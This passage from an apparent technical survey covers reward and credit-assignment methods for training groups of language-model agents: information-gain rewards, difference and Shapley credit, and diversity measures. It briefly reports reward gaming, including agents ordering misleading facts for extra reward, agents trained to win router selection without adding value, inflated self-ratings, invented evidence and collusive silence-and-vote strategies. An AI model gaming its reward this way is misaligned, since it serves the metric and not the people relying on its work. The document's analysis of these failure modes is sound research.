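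Sharing would earn a positive reward on average even without this rule. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) distinguishes between the expected gain from information, which can't be negative for a consistent Bayesian, and the gain in a particular case, which can. An agent who knows only Hilltop's rent can't tell which site is best. In 17 of the 21 possible tables, the answer is Harbour and the report is worth +0.70 bits. In the other four, the answer is Hilltop and the report is worth −1.39 bits, so the average is +0.30. The rule mainly prevents a misleading penalty in games where the gain is negative.

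Setting negative values to zero can also change which policy is best. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, cite a theorem that adding the change in some function of beliefs to a reward leaves the best policy the same, because gains and losses cancel over a conversation. The three values above add up to one bit in any order. With negative values set to zero, they add up to 2.39 bits in the order shown and 1.70 if Hilltop's access comes first, so an agent could earn more reward by giving the misleading fact first. CoSIR's training gives agents little chance to learn this, because it credits each message only for its immediate effect.

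All of these rules depend on reading the messages correctly. A frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, combined with hand-written rules, extracts the ratings and requests from the text, and its mistakes would misassign credit. But because the parser is fixed, agents gain nothing from using a private code. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at once, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. This strategy won nearly every game against an impostor that hadn't adapted to it. The researchers prevented it by freezing one crewmate.

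### Results on seven other tasks

CoSIR trained three small models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, with copies of one policy playing all the agents. At each turn, the model wrote 16 alternative messages for the same conversation, and the program scored them all and picked one at random to continue. The alternatives formed a fair sampling group because they answered the same prompt. Training used three rounds of 60 games and took about 15 hours per model. To encourage questions early on, CoSIR added example requests whenever the evaluator ranked a request as the best move.

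They then tested the models on seven tasks that don't use rating tables. HiddenBench consists of hidden profiles. In SILO-BENCH, agents compute something from data divided among them, and in SplitQA, they combine facts from two documents. Einstein Puzzles and Collaboration Tax test other forms of coordination. The remaining two aren't group discussions. In BenchForm, the model gives a single answer under peer pressure, and in MathChat, it works with a program that runs tools.

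The comparison included two prompting methods that add steps before each public message. In Theory of Mind, an agent first writes a private description of beliefs, while in TalkHier it drafts a message, gets a review and revises. The most informative alternative is *Outcome-RL*, which uses the same self-play, starting models and example requests as CoSIR but rewards only the team's final outcome. The table gives the sum of the seven scores, each out of 100.

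| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 352.6 | 333.2 | 208.0 |
| Theory of Mind | 354.2 | 319.2 | 188.5 |
| TalkHier | 364.7 | 321.8 | 203.5 |
| Outcome-RL | 363.7 | 334.9 | 211.1 |
| CoSIR | 384.4 | 357.9 | 235.9 |

CoSIR improved on the untrained model in all 21 combinations of model and task, by an average of 3.5 to 4.6 points per task. It beat Outcome-RL by 3.0 to 3.6 points per task. The gains were uneven, as the scores for Qwen3-8B show.

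| Task | Untrained | Outcome-RL | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| SILO-BENCH | 63.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| SplitQA | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| MathChat | 78.5 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| BenchForm | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Einstein Puzzles | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Collaboration Tax | 35.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 |

Scores improved the most on HiddenBench, the task most like the training games. With Gemma, however, Outcome-RL scored slightly higher there than CoSIR, at 41.2 against 40.0. TalkHier was the best method on BenchForm with all three models.

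Each score is an average over four runs, and many of the differences on single tasks are within the variation between runs. The totals are more reliable, since CoSIR leads Outcome-RL by 21 to 25 points and the reported standard deviations imply a standard error of just under six points for that difference. However, the four runs seem to repeat the evaluation of one trained model, so they don't measure how much luck in training contributed. Luck is a less likely explanation because the results are similar for three models.

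### Why the information rewards may have worked better

CoSIR's advantage over Outcome-RL could come from what it rewards, from its more frequent and precise feedback, or from both. CoSIR scores every alternative message, while Outcome-RL spreads one result over a whole discussion. That difference might help even if the score had little to do with information. The researchers also didn't remove the rewards for statements, requests and private answers one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

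The experiment by Chaudhuri and Ghosh suggests that the form of the outcome score matters. They gave all the speakers the same reward, a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a mark for right or wrong. On questions that require the images, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 34.7%. Adding credit for each speaker's own message raised it only to 35.2%, and a single model that saw every image reached 38.7%. A graded team score can therefore teach speakers a lot even if messages aren't scored individually. But the speakers sent only one message each and couldn't reply to each other, which makes shared credit easier to learn from than in a long discussion.

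Longer interactions are harder. When agents in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) were rewarded only for winning hidden-role games, their average reward in Werewolf peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. With a direct reward for identifying hidden teams in the game Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose steadily from about 0.55 to 0.78. The study is unfinished, and its text describes another model's training curve as a placeholder, but the pattern fits CoSIR's advantage over Outcome-RL.

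### How the conversations changed

If CoSIR works as intended, trained agents should share more of what they know. On three of the tasks, the CoSIR researchers measured how much agents shared before and after training.

| Behaviour (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts disclosed, HiddenBench | 68.5 → 74.3 | 24.5 → 33.9 | 9.9 → 15.3 |
| Agents listing all their own data, SILO-BENCH | 55.3 → 65.4 | 74.8 → 78.4 | 76.8 → 85.9 |
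| Agents stating their supporting fact, SplitQA | 52.9 → 58.2 | 56.8 → 62.9 | 33.6 → 35.7 |

Qwen3-8B agents also shared information earlier, disclosing 69.0% of their private HiddenBench facts in their first message, up from 61.1%. This gave the other agents more time to respond.

One SILO-BENCH example shows how sharing data can help. Four agents had to count how often a word appeared in lists divided among them. The untrained agents repeated their counts without showing the lists and agreed on 18, when the answer was 5. After training, one agent still claimed that its list didn't contain the word, but it also wrote out the list. Another agent saw the word there twice and corrected the total. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often sharing helps.

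The increases are moderate, and more disclosure doesn't fully account for the scores. Trained Qwen3-4B agents disclosed 33.9% of their HiddenBench facts and scored 71.9. Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% and scored only slightly higher, at 75.0. The measure counts a fact as disclosed when a message contains at least 60% of its content words, so it may miss paraphrases. The models can also reason at length in private before their final votes, which may make up for an incomplete discussion.

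An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, checked conversations from HiddenBench, SplitQA and MathChat for failures. Agents ignored others' input in 22.8% of conversations after training, down from 26.3%, and went ahead without needed clarification in 32.0%, down from 36.4%. They withheld information in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% after. They still repeated steps in about 85% of conversations, so the rating game's small penalty for repetition had no visible effect outside that game. They failed to recognise when to stop in 22.4% of conversations, up from 18.5%. The reward doesn't train agents to end a discussion, because every game has a fixed number of rounds.

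The training did little harm to the models' general abilities. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following changed by less than one point.

### Tasks without a list of facts

CoSIR's reward requires a known correct answer, a complete list of the relevant facts and a rule for what those facts imply. Real discussions rarely have all three. Even in the rating game, the evaluator simplifies by treating all tables without a tie as equally likely, ignoring the conditions that the program used to construct hidden profiles.

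A language model can replace the evaluator when the facts are hard to list. *CIGPO* (2026) trains a single agent to read evidence and rewards each step according to the change in a frozen model's log probability of the correct answer. Freezing that model keeps the standard from shifting as the agent learns. Chaudhuri and Ghosh use a frozen listener similarly. Wan and colleagues reward a chatbot for improving its estimate of a user's hidden traits.

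These substitutes remove the need for a list of facts, but training still requires a correct answer or hidden trait to compare against. They are also less safe when agents write the evidence themselves. A frozen model may raise its probability because a message sounds confident or names the answer, and it has no briefing to check claims against. This would bring back the problem of invented evidence from the *Among Us* experiment. The risk is smaller in *CIGPO*, where the evidence comes from documents.

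For a task such as drafting a policy or comforting a lonely person, there is no correct option, so team surprisal is undefined. CoSIR can improve such conversations only if habits learned in the rating game transfer to them. The seven tests don't show that they do, because they score agents on problems with definite solutions. The reward also favours facts that the listeners lack, so a second proposal earns nothing unless it includes such a fact. A group that needs several good ideas would need a separate reward for diversity.

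## Dividing the group's reward among its members

CoSIR can score each message separately because a program can calculate how much it lowers team surprisal. In many other tasks, the only available score is for the group's result. The designer then has to give every member that same score or find a way to divide it.

### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

Suppose each member of a group has an even chance of finding one fact that nobody else can find, and the team reward is the number of facts found. If agent A finds its fact, the reward always rises by 1. The rest of the reward depends on the teammates' luck, and its variance is 1/4 with one teammate and 7/4 with seven. The training algorithm therefore needs about seven times as many conversations with seven teammates as with one to measure the effect of A's work as precisely.

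*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that a shared reward gives every agent the correct expected update for improving the whole system's performance. The update is noisy because the reward also depends on chance variation in the other agents' outputs. The paper also proves that a designer can subtract a baseline from the reward without changing the expected update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own output. Assigning credit by subtracting such a baseline can therefore help only by reducing noise.

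Reducing noise doesn't by itself end free-riding, because even the correct expected update won't improve an agent when the others already do its share of the work.

### Difference rewards and Shapley credit

Wolpert and Tumer developed the difference reward in work that includes *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). It compares the group's actual score with the score it would have had without one member. If $M$ is the full group and $v(S)$ is the score of any subset $S$ of its members, the difference reward of member $i$ is

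$$D_i = v(M) - v(M \setminus \{i\}) .$$

Shapley credit comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on cooperative games. It imagines that the $n$ members join one at a time, and averages what member $i$ adds on arrival over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big) .$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

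Suppose three agents check a document for errors. Agent A reports two true findings, x and y. Agent B reports only y, and Agent C reports z, which is false. The group's score is the number of distinct true findings minus the number of distinct false ones, which is 2 − 1 = 1.

Without A, the group would have only y and z and would score 0, so A's difference reward is 1. Removing B would not change the score, so B gets 0. Removing C would raise the score to 2, so C gets −1. Under Shapley credit, A gets 1.5, the average of the 2 it adds when it joins before B and the 1 it adds when it joins after B. B adds 1 before A and 0 after A, so it gets 0.5. C lowers the score by 1 in every order, so it gets −1.

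| Rule | A (x and y) | B (y) | C (false z) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Own score | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley credit | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The team reward gives C as much credit for its error as it gives A for two findings. Scoring each member individually penalizes C, but it gives B full marks for a finding the group already had. Training on individual scores therefore gives members no incentive to look beyond the same easy findings.

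With difference rewards, neither A nor B gets credit for y, because the group still has y if either one leaves. This removes the reward for duplicated work, but A and B could both gradually stop reporting y. Once one of them stops, the other earns full credit for it, so the group loses y only if both stop at about the same time. Shapley credit splits the value of y between A and B, and the members' credits add up to the group's score.

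Difference rewards can also leave shared errors unpenalized. If B had also reported z, removing either B or C would still leave z in the list, so neither would lose any reward for it. Shapley credit would deduct 0.5 from each. This matters for copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

Shapley credit also has a drawback, since it gives B 0.5 for a report that adds nothing to what the group has. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that comparing the full group with the group minus one member gives a valid training signal. Shapley credit also includes comparisons between smaller groups, for which they find no such guarantee, so it can train the models towards a slightly different goal from the team score.

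Neither difference rewards nor Shapley credit can separate members whose contributions are all necessary. The clinic group needs three private facts to choose Hilltop. If all three agents share theirs, removing any one makes the group fail, so each gets a difference reward of 1 and a Shapley credit of 1/3. If A stays silent and the group fails, everyone gets 0, including B and C, who shared their facts. In both cases, the two rules give the same signal as the team reward, apart from scale. They help when C writes "I agree" and the group would have guessed Hilltop anyway, because C then gets nothing.

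Exact Shapley credit requires a score for every subset of the group, or 16 subsets for four agents and 256 for eight. Difference rewards need only one extra score per member. Either method takes little compute if a program can delete a member's claims from a finished list. In a conversation, the others might have written something different without that member, so an accurate comparison may require a new conversation.

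### The contradiction audit

He et al. compared ways of dividing the reward on a task where subsets of the group are easy to score. They collected documentation from software projects such as NumPy and the Linux kernel, then used a language model to plant 20 contradictions in each collection by rewriting some passages to conflict with others. The agents search and read the passages, post messages on a shared board, and submit pairs of contradictory passages with quotations from both. The group's answer is the combined list of distinct pairs.

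If the list has $m$ pairs, $h$ of them are right and $t$ contradictions exist, *precision* is $h/m$ and *recall* is $h/t$. The training reward used *F1*, which combines them as $2h/(m+t)$. With $R$ for the group's F1 score and $n$ for the number of members, member $i$ receives the credit

$$u_i = 0.25\,R + 0.75\,n f_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is the member's Shapley credit after half of each positive share is transferred to the members whose messages the finding cites. The formula keeps a small team reward and scales the individual part so that the average credit equals $R$. In the three-agent example, with no citations, A would get 3.63, B 1.38 and C −2.00, which average to 1.

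The choice of score determines when a doubtful claim is worth reporting. Reporting a claim that has probability $q$ of being true changes the expected F1 from $2h/(m+t)$ to $2(h+q)/(m+t+1)$. This is an improvement exactly when $q > h/(m+t)$, which is half the current F1.

| Score | Report a claim when |
|---|---|
| Recall | $q > 0$ |
| F1 | $q > \text{F1}/2$ |
| +1 for a true claim, $-c$ for a false one | $q > c/(1+c)$ |

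Untrained groups of four had an F1 of 0.105, so even a claim with a 6% chance of being right was worth reporting. In the three-agent example, $c$ is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B agents in groups of four for 40 steps and tested them in groups of four and eight on held-out documentation. All values in the table are percentages.

| Training | Recall (4 agents) | F1 (4) | Precision (4) | Recall (8 agents) | F1 (8) | Precision (8) |
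|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 10.5 | 33.3 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 33.9 |
| Own success | 5.5 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Imitating successful runs | 7.8 | 12.3 | 30.9 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 22.7 |
| Team reward | 8.3 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 13.7 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 14.2 | 20.1 | 49.7 |

When each agent was trained on its own success, its F1 working alone more than doubled, but groups of these agents scored below untrained groups. A single agent finds few contradictions, so its own F1 is low and almost any guess is worth making. When the group merges its members' lists, the correct findings overlap but the wrong guesses accumulate.

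In groups of four, the team reward raised recall and more than halved precision, but did not lower F1. A rough calculation from these percentages suggests that the groups went from about four claims to eleven, with fewer than two of the eleven right. Groups with Shapley credit made about three claims and also got nearly two right. In groups of eight, the team reward also lowered F1.

In one run in the study's appendix, a member who made only wrong claims received the same team reward as the two who found real contradictions. The reporting thresholds can't explain why Shapley credit did better, because both methods used F1. A plausible explanation is that, with a threshold near 5%, groups that claim more tend to score higher. The team reward then reinforces every claim in those runs, while Shapley credit can reward one member's correct claim and penalize another's error in the same run. The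 study doesn't test this explanation directly.

The benefit with eight agents was mostly in precision. F1 rose only from 19.5 to 20.1 and recall from 13.0 to 14.2. The test covers 16 sets of documentation with two random seeds, so a 0.6-point gain in F1 is too small to establish an improvement. The agents were also weak auditors under every rule, and the best groups of four missed about 18 of the 20 contradictions.

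The training records are less favourable to Shapley credit. Over the first ten steps, claims per run rose from 3.6 to 4.8, and precision on the training tasks fell from 25% to 20%. In other runs, the choice of score made a large difference. With recall as the score and own success as the rule, claims rose from 0.8 to 36 per run in about 30 steps, and precision fell from 34% to 5%. With Shapley credit and a penalty of $c = 0.5$, precision rose from 28% to between 42% and 54%, but the groups then made at most two claims per run, because models this small seldom have even one-third confidence in anything they find.

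The transfer along citations seems to matter little. He and colleagues tested it in a version of the task where each agent could open only its own share of the passages. After 20 steps, F1 had risen by 3.0 points with the transfer and 2.5 without it, with each figure uncertain by about two points either way.

### Leaving one agent out of the decision

*Learning to Deliberate* uses a difference reward for groups that settle on one answer. Each agent repeatedly chooses whether to keep its answer, revise it or adopt another agent's, and training changes only the small network that makes this choice. The reward for a choice is

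$$r = (\text{own answer right after} - \text{right before}) + (\text{group right with agent} - \text{right without agent}),$$

where "right" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0. If the group decides by vote, a program can recount the votes without the agent, so the second term costs no extra text. It does require an answer key.

The first term helps with hidden profiles. The first clinic agent to switch from Harbour to Hilltop earns 1 for correcting itself, even if the others outvote it. The second term is zero whenever the vote isn't close. If Agent A convinces B and C to choose Hilltop, the vote is unanimous and a recount without A gives the same result. B and C each earn 1 for changing their minds, but A earns nothing for convincing them, because the recount removes only A's vote, not its influence on theirs.

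*Learning to Deliberate* reports an average gain of 4 to 5 percentage points over six other methods. That figure is for the complete system, which also uses a new training algorithm based on the rank of each reward, so it doesn't show how much the credit rule contributed.

### Comparing a pair with one agent alone

Another way to find out what an agent adds is to run the task without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this with two agents that solve mathematics problems. The Thinker writes some reasoning, and the Solver reads it and gives the answer. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer each problem without the Thinker's message.

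| Pair's answer | Solver's answer alone | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

The same comparison can't be made for the Solver, because the pair has no answer without it. Its reward combines the scores of the pair's answer and the solo answer, with more weight on the pair's score if the Thinker has been useful before.

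CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, with all four models in the main comparison. Across all the tests in that comparison, it scored higher in 13 of 18 cases. Results on smaller tests varied widely. On AMC23, where each problem is worth 2.5 points, CCPO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.5 to 52.5 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 57.5 to 45.0. With a different training algorithm, an OLMo model scored 84.4 on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0 with the shared reward. Each result comes from a single run, and sampling error on 500 problems is about two points, so these experiments don't establish a reliable advantage.

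The method adds an extra Solver answer to every run, and Li and colleagues did not give the shared-reward method the same amount of computation. The Thinker also contributed little in some pairs. Removing it after training lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 61.0 to 56.4 for the smallest model, but by less than two points for the two larger models tested.

A more basic doubt is that subtracting the solo score may not help the Thinker under GRPO. Li and colleagues prove that this subtraction can reduce noise compared with a reward that has no baseline, but GRPO already subtracts the average reward over all runs of the same problem. The solo answers don't depend on the Thinker's messages, so their expected score is the same in every run and cancels when GRPO subtracts the average, leaving only their random variation. For example, if two Thinker messages both lead to correct answers, one can get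 0 because its paired solo answer was right, while the other gets +1 because its solo answer was wrong. Apart from rescaling, the subtraction may therefore add noise to the Thinker's signal, and CCPO's gains could come from the Solver's reward instead.

The same study presents SEPO, a method that needs less computation, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. The reward is +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the ratings adjust each agent's reward by a fraction of at most 0.2. A higher rating increases an agent's reward when the answer is right and its penalty when the answer is wrong. This discourages agents from overrating themselves on problems the pair usually fails, but on problems the pair usually solves, an agent could increase its reward by rating itself highly. On MATH500, SEPO scored within 0.2 points of the shared reward in two of the three set-ups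 tested and 1.4 points higher in the third.

### SHARP: hiding one worker's result

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), applies a similar comparison to larger groups. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code to complete them. All of them are copies of one model with different prompts. To find a worker's credit, a program hides its contribution and checks whether the final answer is still right. The total reward is

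$$0.9 \times \text{accuracy of the final answer} + 0.9 \times \text{agent's credit} + 0.1 \times \text{valid tool use} .$$

Each worker's credit is a difference reward, because it compares the full group with the group minus that worker, though the researchers call it Shapley-based. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The planner therefore loses little for assigning a harmful subtask, apart from the effect on accuracy.

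SHARP averaged 32.6% on four question-answering tests, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, an earlier method that gives the planner and workers the same accuracy reward. The largest gain was on MuSiQue, the only test with related training questions, where the score rose from 47.0 to 50.8. On FRAMES, the score rose only from 37.1 to 37.3. Giving credit to both roles seems to matter, since the MuSiQue score was 47.6 when only the planner received credit and 48.0 when only the workers did.

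The extra comparisons nearly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained system used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. MATPO did not get the extra training time, which could explain part of SHARP's advantage.

After training, the comparisons gave positive credit to about 13% of worker calls and negative credit to 4%. For the other 83%, they found no effect on whether the answer was right, so the credit provides little information about most calls. It may also miss some real contributions, because SHARP hides one worker but leaves the other agents' interactions unchanged. If a later worker has repeated the hidden finding, the group can still answer correctly, and the worker who found it gets no credit.

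The credit is also only as accurate as the answer key. One question in the study asks which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the group answered accordingly. Without the worker, the planner reasoned towards the Democratic-Republican Party, which was founded later. The study lists this worker as harmful, meaning it received negative credit for accurate information.

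### When the reward covers only one agent's answer

In some groups, several agents answer the same question separately, and a program called a *router* picks one answer to use instead of combining them. Only that answer gets a score, so feedback on the others is missing. Ben-Gal and Tong call this *filtered feedback*.

Suppose the router picks Agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and Agent 2's with probability 0.2. An obvious rule is to reward only the agent whose answer the router picked. The table compares Agent 1's average reward under this rule with the shared reward and with Agent 1's difference reward. For the difference reward, we assume that the router would always use Agent 2 if Agent 1 were absent.

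| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Shared reward | Reward only if picked | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are right, Agent 1 adds nothing to the group's reward, yet it earns 0.8 because the router picks it most often. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the picked agent trains agents to be picked, even when this only takes selections from an equally good agent. The error in an agent's expected update equals the effect of the reward that agent takes from the others.

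A difference reward avoids this bias but requires Agent 2's score even when the router has picked Agent 1. The system can estimate that score from the router's probabilities, without generating more text. The router picks Agent 2 in only one run out of five, so the system multiplies Agent 2's score by five in those runs and uses zero in the others. The estimate is correct on average, but when Agent 2's answer is right, it is 5 in some runs and 0 in the rest.

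Noise in the estimates of each agent's contribution can cancel the benefit of assigning credit more accurately. In Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis, the noise in an agent's update has three parts: one that no baseline can remove, one that depends on how far the baseline is from the best one, and one that comes from estimating the baseline. A contribution signal is worth using only if the better baseline removes more noise than the estimation adds.

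Their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fit this account. With nine Llama-3.2-3B agents, a difference-style signal learned faster than the shared reward and remained stable at twice the learning rate. With three agents, training showed no clear difference between the signals. Better credit should matter more in larger groups, where a shared reward varies with the luck of more teammates. However, these agents never read each other's answers, so the result may not apply to groups that converse.

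### Changing the payoffs instead of estimating credit

A designer can also set the payoffs to remove the incentive to free-ride. Economists study this incentive with the *public goods game*. Suppose each of three agents can make an effort that lowers its own reward by 1 and produces 1.8 for the group, which the agents split equally. An agent gets back only 0.6 from its own effort, a net loss of 0.4, so it does better by letting the others work. If all three reason this way, they earn nothing, although each would earn 0.8 if everyone made the effort.

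If the team reward were not divided, each agent would receive the full 1.8 and would gain by contributing. An agent would again have an incentive to free-ride if it lost more by making an effort than it gained, for instance because of a penalty on long messages. In the three-agent game with a divided reward, a bonus of 0.5 for each contributor would also remove the incentive to free-ride, because contributing would then bring a net gain of 0.1 whatever the others did.

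MAC-SPGG (Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game), a method from 2025, applies this idea to language models. The agents contribute one after another, and each can read the earlier contributions. MAC-SPGG sets the payoffs so that contributing is the only *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which means that no agent can gain by withholding effort at any point in the sequence, given how the later agents will respond.

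The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The costs and benefits must fall within a suitable range, and the designer must be able to measure each contribution. The agents must maximize their own payoffs and anticipate what later agents will do. Language models may not behave this way, and training may not reach the equilibrium even if it exists. The payoffs also encourage whatever the measure counts as a contribution. If a fluent but false report scores highly, every agent can contribute fully by that measure and the group can still choose Harbour.

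## Measuring diversity and adding it to the reward

The payoffs in MAC-SPGG encourage every agent to contribute, but all the contributions could contain the same idea. A designer who wants several ideas needs a measure of how much the contributions differ and a rule for combining it with a quality score.

### Differences in wording and in meaning

The simplest measure of diversity divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words. Suppose the clinic has opened, and its manager asks the agents how to reduce missed appointments. One agent writes "Send patients a text reminder" and another writes "Message people before their visit". These proposals express the same idea but score 10/10 because they share no words. "Send patients a text reminder" and "Send patients a free taxi" are different ideas but score only 7/10. The measure captures lexical diversity, meaning variety in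 wording, rather than variety in ideas. Counting distinct *n-grams*, or runs of $n$ consecutive words, has the same weakness.

Semantic diversity is variety in meaning. It can be measured with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Averaging this distance over all pairs of texts in a set gives the set's *mean pairwise distance*.

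In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out that this kind of average becomes less sensitive as diversity increases. In a large set divided equally among $k$ unrelated ideas, the average is about $1 - 1/k$. Going from one idea to two therefore adds 0.5, while going from seven to eight adds less than 0.02.

Their alternative estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. It starts from a matrix $K$ with the similarity of every pair of the $n$ texts, where each text has a similarity of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ add up to 1 and show how the set is spread over independent directions of meaning. The Vendi Score is

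$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

| Three texts | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.89 | 0.67 |
| All unrelated | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 1 |

The middle set scores slightly less than 2 because one idea makes up two thirds of it. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores with an adjustable *order*. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. For the middle set, order 0.1 gives 1.99 and the infinite order gives 1.50.

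Two diversity measures can rank the same sets of texts in opposite orders. Six texts that repeat two unrelated ideas three times each have a mean pairwise distance of 0.60 and a Vendi Score of 2. Six texts with a distance of 0.5 between every pair have a lower mean distance, 0.50, but a higher Vendi Score, 3.9. A reward based on mean distance would therefore favour the set that repeats two ideas.

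Neither measure accounts for quality, so three unrelated pieces of nonsense also get a Vendi Score of 3. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a quality metric. Both measures also depend on the embedding model. If its vectors reflect tone, cheerful and stern versions of the same reminder will look like different ideas.

### Rarity and conversational moves

The mean distance and the Vendi Score describe a whole set, but a training algorithm needs a reward for each response. One solution is to measure *rarity*. A program groups responses that have the same meaning, then scores each response by the fraction of the other responses that fall outside its group. If two of four responses are equivalent, those two each score 2/3 and the other two each score 1. Rarity doesn't measure how much responses differ, so a response that suggests a new kind of reminder can score as high as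 one that suggests a free taxi.

A designer could also turn the Vendi Score into a difference reward. In the middle set above, removing the unrelated text lowers the score from 1.89 to 1, so that text would earn 0.89. Removing one of the duplicates raises the score to 2, so each duplicate would earn −0.11.

In a conversation, messages can differ in wording and topic while doing the same thing. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied this in emotional support in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. They trained a classifier to label each sentence by which of ten moves it makes, such as validating feelings, asking a question or giving advice. They calculated *stickiness*, the probability that a move used in one turn is repeated in the next. It was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). BERTScore, a measure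 of semantic similarity, was about 0.86 for both people and models, so it didn't show this difference.

Stickiness doesn't measure whether a move suits the moment. A supporter that switched between questions and advice on a fixed schedule would get a low stickiness score whatever the other person wrote.

### Adding diversity to quality or multiplying them

The obvious way to use a diversity measure is to add it to the quality score. The table shows the result for three responses when both scores run from 0 to 1.

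| Response | Quality $Q$ | Distance $D$ | $Q + D$ | $Q \times D$ | $Q \times (1 + D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good answer that repeats the others | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Good answer with a new idea | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

With the sum, nonsense scores higher than a good repeated answer. With the plain product, both score zero, so a group that agrees on a good solution gets no reward for it. The last column avoids both problems. Its general form is $Q \times (1 + wD)$, where the weight $w$ sets how much a new idea can add to the reward.

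A sum can also be safe if the weight on diversity is small enough. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, trained models with the reward

$$R = \delta \times \text{accuracy} + (1 - \delta) \times \text{diversity},$$

where diversity measures the variety of words and structure within one reasoning text. If accuracy is either 0 or 1 and $\delta$ is above 0.5, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. Compared with training on accuracy alone, this reward raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all six main tests, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on four of the tests, two of them by no more than 0.2 points, and lost about 2.5 points on each of the others.

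Wang and colleagues describe the diversity term as reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee covers bonuses that cancel out over an episode. The diversity term doesn't cancel out, so of two correct answers, the one with more varied text always earns more.

The product form removes the incentive to write nonsense, but it multiplies any bias in the quality score by $1 + D$. If a judge adds 0.1 to the quality of long answers, a long answer at distance 1 gains 0.2 under $Q \times (1 + D)$, compared with 0.1 under the sum. A judge that underrates unfamiliar ideas causes a worse problem. If it gives a quality of 0.3 to an excellent but unusual proposal at distance 1, the proposal's reward is only 0.6, less than that of the good repeated answer. A reward model is least reliable on texts unlike its training data, so this error is most likely for the ideas that a diversity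 reward should encourage.

Multiplying a response's quality score by its diversity also requires the score to have a meaningful zero, which scores from preference-trained reward models lack. If one response has a raw score of 1 and a diversity of 1, and another has a score of 2 and a diversity of 0.6, the products are 1 and 1.2, so the second response wins. Adding 10 to both raw scores leaves the reward model's ranking unchanged, but the products become 11 and 7.2, so the first response wins. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by passing each raw score through a curve that maps it to a value between 0 and 1, with a threshold for acceptable quality.

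### GAPO: rewarding rare answers

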